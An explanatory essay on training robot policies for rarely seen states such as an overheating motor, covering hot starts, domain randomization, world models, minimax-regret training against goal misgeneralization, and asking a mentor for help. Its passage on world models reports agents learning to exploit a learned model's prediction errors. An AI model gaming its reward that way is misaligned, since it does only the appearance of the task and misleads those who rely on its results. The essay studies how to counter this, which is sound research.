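An unused flag can still do harm, because the robot may react arbitrarily if a loose wire produces the first "hot" reading. Extra inputs can also hinder learning. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, found that training became less stable when they gave a robot arm's policy more observations. They gave the additional information only to the critic, which estimates future reward. The finished robot doesn't need those inputs because it doesn't need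 a critic.

It is hard to be sure that a state will never occur. With the two gears, an exact heat flag is worth 4.6p per step when the motor is hot in a small fraction p of steps. If the flag costs the equivalent of 0.001 per step, it is worth including once p exceeds about 0.02%. If a motor is either hot or cool for a whole session, the designer would need about 14,000 independent sessions without a hot motor to be 95% confident that p is below that figure. Knowing how heavy the parcels can get and how fast the motor heats up is probably a better guide than the training records.

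A designer can sometimes leave the signal out, even though the dangerous states occur, by training the agent to avoid them. Ségas and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot that never observes its motor temperatures. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of over four hours each. The model predicts the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle if the robot kept walking the same way, and the reward penalizes the highest prediction. A real motor temperature hardly changes during a training episode, but the prediction changes within one stride, so the robot can learn which ways of walking make the motors hot.

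With a 5 kg load, this robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. The comparison robot overheated after 19 minutes, although its room was 4 °C cooler. In simulation, the new controller followed speed commands 18–19% less accurately on stairs. It also walks the same way whether its motors are hot or cool, so it can't slow down if, for example, dirt blocks one motor's cooling. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate program that adjusts the speed when the model predicts trouble.

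### Starting in the missing states

The most direct way to get hot motors into training is to start some sessions with the motor already hot. Unlike exploration, this works even if the sessions are too short to heat a motor.

Qian and colleagues set the limit for their robot's motors at 60 °C and started training episodes with motor temperatures up to 10 °C above it. Since a motor can't cool much in 20 seconds, they penalized further heating of motors near the limit rather than the temperature itself. On the real robot, with a 3 kg load, all motors stayed below the limit for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. The controller that overheated in about seven minutes was apparently trained the same way except for the temperature reward. If so, training with hot motors and temperature readings was not enough to prevent overheating without a reward that depended on temperature.

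The new controller tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool, which limited it on slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) attributes such caution to the heavy weight that designers often put on temperature penalties. Its remedy is to train an ordinary walking policy first, then a second policy that corrects the first one's actions based on motor temperatures.

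Yin and colleagues used varied starts for a different reason. Their robot arm had to insert a peg, screw a leg onto a table and push a drawer into a cabinet, and an agent that always starts with an empty gripper rarely stumbles on a success. Their program therefore started sessions in four kinds of situation:

- the gripper somewhere above the table, away from the object
- the gripper at or near the object
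- the gripper holding the object in the air
- the object already partly in place

The agents first learned to complete the task from nearby, then from further away. In simulation, they eventually succeeded in 90–95% of attempts from the ordinary starting positions.

The researchers then trained camera-based policies to imitate these agents, using 80,000 simulated runs, and tested the policies on a real arm. The policies succeeded in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the table leg and 15% with the drawer. A policy that imitated 100 demonstrations on the real arm succeeded in about 2%, but it had so much less data that the comparison is weak evidence about starting states. A more relevant test was done in simulation, where the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often when the researchers narrowed the range of grasps in the starting states.

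The method needs a simulator that can start in any state, a check that discards physically impossible states, and a lot of computation. With fewer simulations running in parallel, the agents made progress from states near the goal but struggled to learn the whole task.

The designer also has to decide how many sessions start with a hot motor, because the robot learns the best response for that proportion. Suppose it acts on a single reading of the original flag and later works in a building where the motor is always cool. The robot loses 0.04 per step to false alarms if the motor was hot in 5% of training steps, but 0.4 per step if the motor was hot in half of them, because it then learns to always use the slow gear. An exact flag avoids this trade-off, since the best response to it is the same however often the motor is hot.

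### Varying the environment

Domain randomization changes the environment for each training session by drawing settings such as the load, floor friction or room temperature at random from ranges the designer has chosen. The agent can then learn a policy that copes with the whole range, including how to respond to any observation that reveals the current settings. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), roboticists first used the method in 2017 to train an object detector on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

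Scores in the training simulator may not show that the variation is too small. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares controllers trained with and without randomization. Both kinds stayed upright about equally often in simulation, each under its own training conditions. On the real bicycle, the controllers trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

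Results depend on which settings vary in training and how widely. *AffordSim* (2026) describes a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate after training on simulated demonstrations. The best of five models succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts when the object's position, the lighting and the background had all varied in training, but in only 1 of 10 when the position had not. In the test, the banana lay within a 10 cm window. Training on a 10 cm window gave 3 successes in 10, a 20 cm window gave 5, and a 30 cm window gave 4. The wider windows also came with more demonstrations, and with so few attempts, the results for 20 cm and 30 cm are practically the same, but there is no sign that the widest window helped further.

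Randomizing floor colours would not help the parcel robot learn from its heat flag. Randomizing loads would help little in a short session, because motors heat up slowly. The designer would also need long sessions, or sessions that start with the motors already hot. If the thermometer's scale ends below the temperatures that matter, no variation will help until the designer changes the sensor's range.

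Designers can use a robot's failures in deployment to decide what to vary in its training data. *Fail2Progress* (2025) describes a robot that generates simulated training data resembling its own failures. The robot succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 48% when the data came from randomized objects and surroundings. This method requires at least one failure, which is acceptable if the robot drops a cup but less so if it burns out a motor.

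### Simulated and imagined experience

Both methods usually rely on a simulator, and engineers who know the physics can simulate states that no robot has visited. The thermal model of Ségas and colleagues predicted motor temperatures with an average error below 1 °C in 21 runs that they hadn't used to fit it, including runs on a second robot and with loads of up to 10 kg. Once someone has built and checked a model like this, simulating a hot motor takes almost no effort.

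A world model is a simulator that a program learns from recorded experience. An agent can practise in it, using what is called imagined experience. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the model's accuracy and the coverage of its data limit what this practice can achieve. If the data comes only from the cool room, it includes no examples of a motor overheating, so practising in the model can't reliably teach the robot what the flag means.

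World models can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action. The model sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the real attempt failed. Small errors also accumulate, because the model builds each prediction on its previous ones. An agent trained on these predictions learns to exploit the errors.

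To address this, they started some imagined episodes close to the critical moments, especially those where the current policy had failed, so that the model had less to predict before reaching them. They also retrained the model on new experience after the policy had changed. On a set of simulated tasks, this raised a policy's success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 2,500 episodes of actual experience reached 44.6%. Starting near failures would also work for the heat flag, but only if the model's data included some overheated motors.

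### Training on the situations with the most regret

With all these methods, the designer has to guess which situations matter and how often to include them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, studies a way to automate part of this choice, though for proxy goals rather than proxy signals.

The expected regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

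G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return under the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than an amount C short of the best return for the true goal. For example, suppose a mouse should find cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing, because the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and get nothing.

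Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β be their share in use. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

Theorem 1 covers ordinary training, which maximizes the average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, where it falls more than βC short of the best return. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

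Theorem 2 covers training that minimizes the largest regret over all levels, known as minimax expected regret. Any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return in use, whatever mixture of these levels occurs there. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in every one, so the minimum of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average under any mixture. The bound doesn't depend on α, but it covers only levels that the training program can choose.

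### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three kinds of small computer-generated maze. In the first, the cheese was normally in the top left corner. In the second, it was normally on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse had to open chests with keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key was worth collecting, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training levels, with 0% and 100% tested for comparison.

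All agents learned with PPO and differed only in how their training levels were chosen. Domain randomization drew new levels from the fixed mixture. Prioritized level replay stored the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained only on those. ACCEL did the same but also made small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

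Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer, the agents still moved competently but pursued the proxy goal. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. Training for up to 7.5 times as long helped in the dish maze when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but helped much less when such levels were rarer.

In the corner maze, both regret-based methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some versions worked with fewer. The best version combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level. It did well in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. These methods took roughly twice as long to run because they also had to play levels just to estimate regret.

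Such exact calculations are rarely possible outside small mazes. The more realistic versions treated the agent's highest return so far in a level as the best possible return. In the key maze, this made ACCEL worse than domain randomization. With few chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so the estimate of the best return was too low and ACCEL passed over the levels that mattered. Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

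The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels to find, unless the random changes could create them. When ACCEL could move the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even if their share was zero. Even successful agents sometimes missed the cheese at particular positions.

In the corner and key mazes, the researchers tried the seemingly simpler method of training on the levels where the agent earns least, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. In the corner maze, levels where walls blocked the way to the cheese typically came to make up about 80% of the store. Such levels have zero regret because no policy could do better.

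### A rarely informative signal

The paper doesn't apply its theorems to added signals, but the argument for Theorem 1 also applies to them. Suppose the heat flag is exact, and the motor is hot throughout 0.2% of training sessions and cool in the rest. A robot that ignores the flag and always uses the fast gear loses 4.6 per step in the hot sessions, or an average of 0.0092 per step over all sessions. If the designer accepts any robot within 0.01 per step of the best possible average, they would accept this one. In a building where the motor is hot in 5% of sessions, it would lose an average of 0.23 per step.

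With this tolerance, a robot that ignores the flag can pass if hot sessions make up less than about 0.22% of training. At 2%, its average regret would be 0.092 per step and it would fail. Regret is 4.6 per step in hot sessions and zero elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret would pick out the hot sessions by itself, provided that it samples some and estimates their regret well.

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy observes which level it is in, so the theorem is less helpful when the flag makes mistakes. The table compares four policies for a robot that acts on a single reading of the 90% flag. Regret is relative to the better gear for the motor's true condition.

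| Policy | Regret per step, motor cool | Regret per step, motor hot |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 4.6 |
| Slow at "hot" readings | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Slow at "hot" readings and at 51% of "cool" readings | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Always slow | 0.4 | 0 |

The third policy has the smallest worst-case regret, but it uses the slow gear at about half of the "cool" readings. The second policy is much better in a building where the motor is almost always cool. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. It adds a term to the permitted shortfall, which here comes to 0.224 per step if the motor is always cool in use. They note that a refined version of the objective can address this. Letting the robot combine several readings also helps, because it can then be nearly certain of the motor's condition.

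### When training cannot supply the response

The paper states two conditions for its approach. The program must be able to train the agent on the distinguishing levels it finds, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The same conditions apply to hot starts and domain randomization. If a simulator simulates hot motors but not the damage from heat, the robot learns that it can safely ignore the flag, which is worse than learning nothing. If either condition fails, the designer can write the response to the flag by hand or have the robot ask for help.

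A handwritten rule works the first time the signal appears, without any training. The designer could program the parcel robot to switch to the slow gear after four "hot" readings in a row. If the flag's errors are independent, the rule responds to a hot motor after 5.2 steps on average. With a cool motor, it gives a false alarm about once in 11,000 steps.

A rule can fail because it is based on so little information. Ségas and colleagues' robot shuts down when a motor reaches about 86 °C, which protects the motor but ends the job. A gentler rule would cap the motors' torque, or turning force. Ségas and colleagues note that engineers have used such limits mostly on robots with a fixed base or slow movements, where a cap doesn't endanger balance. A walking robot may need full torque to catch itself on a stair. A rule can also put the learned policy in an unfamiliar situation. If the parcel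 robot has hardly used the slow gear since early in training, it may walk badly in that gear, so the designer should train it with the rule switched on at random times.

Asking for help suits situations where the designer can't specify the right response in advance. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They used an agent that had trained on CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose the action, standing in for a human expert.

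In one set of tests, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when its preferred action had an unusually low probability. This improved the results even if it asked rarely, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Using software that detects unusual observations to decide when to ask worked somewhat better, especially when the software analysed the agent's internal representation of the screen. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using this software, and clearly better than asking when unsure.

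To find out why, the researchers trained programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. A program that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mainly near ledges, where coins often were. The agent had apparently kept no information about the coin because it had never needed any.

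A robot that trained in the cool room may have the same weakness. If its network is just as sure of the fast gear when the flag first reads "hot", the robot won't ask for help. The request should therefore depend directly on the flag's reading rather than on the robot's uncertainty.

Help also takes people's time, and it may come too late. If a hundred robots each take one step per second and call someone after four "hot" readings in a row, they produce a false call about every two minutes. When a call is real, some motors heat up so fast that a person has little time to respond. In a test in *Olaf* (2025), a robot character's neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds when the controller had trained without a temperature reward. A robot like that needs an automatic response first, and a person can then decide whether it should continue.
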